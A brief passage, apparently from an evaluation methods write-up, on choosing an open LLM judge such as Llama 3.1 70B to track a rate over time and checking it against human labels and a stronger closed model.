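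A fixed open judge is better for tracking a rate over time, if it is reasonably accurate. Llama 3.1 70B is a plausible candidate, since it agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4o did. It also ranked the eight models in the same order as GPT-4.1 mini did, although this doesn't show that either judge's rates are correct.

A judge's error rates can shift when the generator changes, even if the judge stays the same, so the developer needs people to label a fresh sample after each major change.

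A stronger closed model can help choose that sample. The developer can run it on some of the texts that the open judge passed, then have people read the ones it flags and a random selection of the rest. If the developer later replaces the open judge, scoring the same stored texts with the old and new judges will show how much of any change in the rate comes from the replacement.
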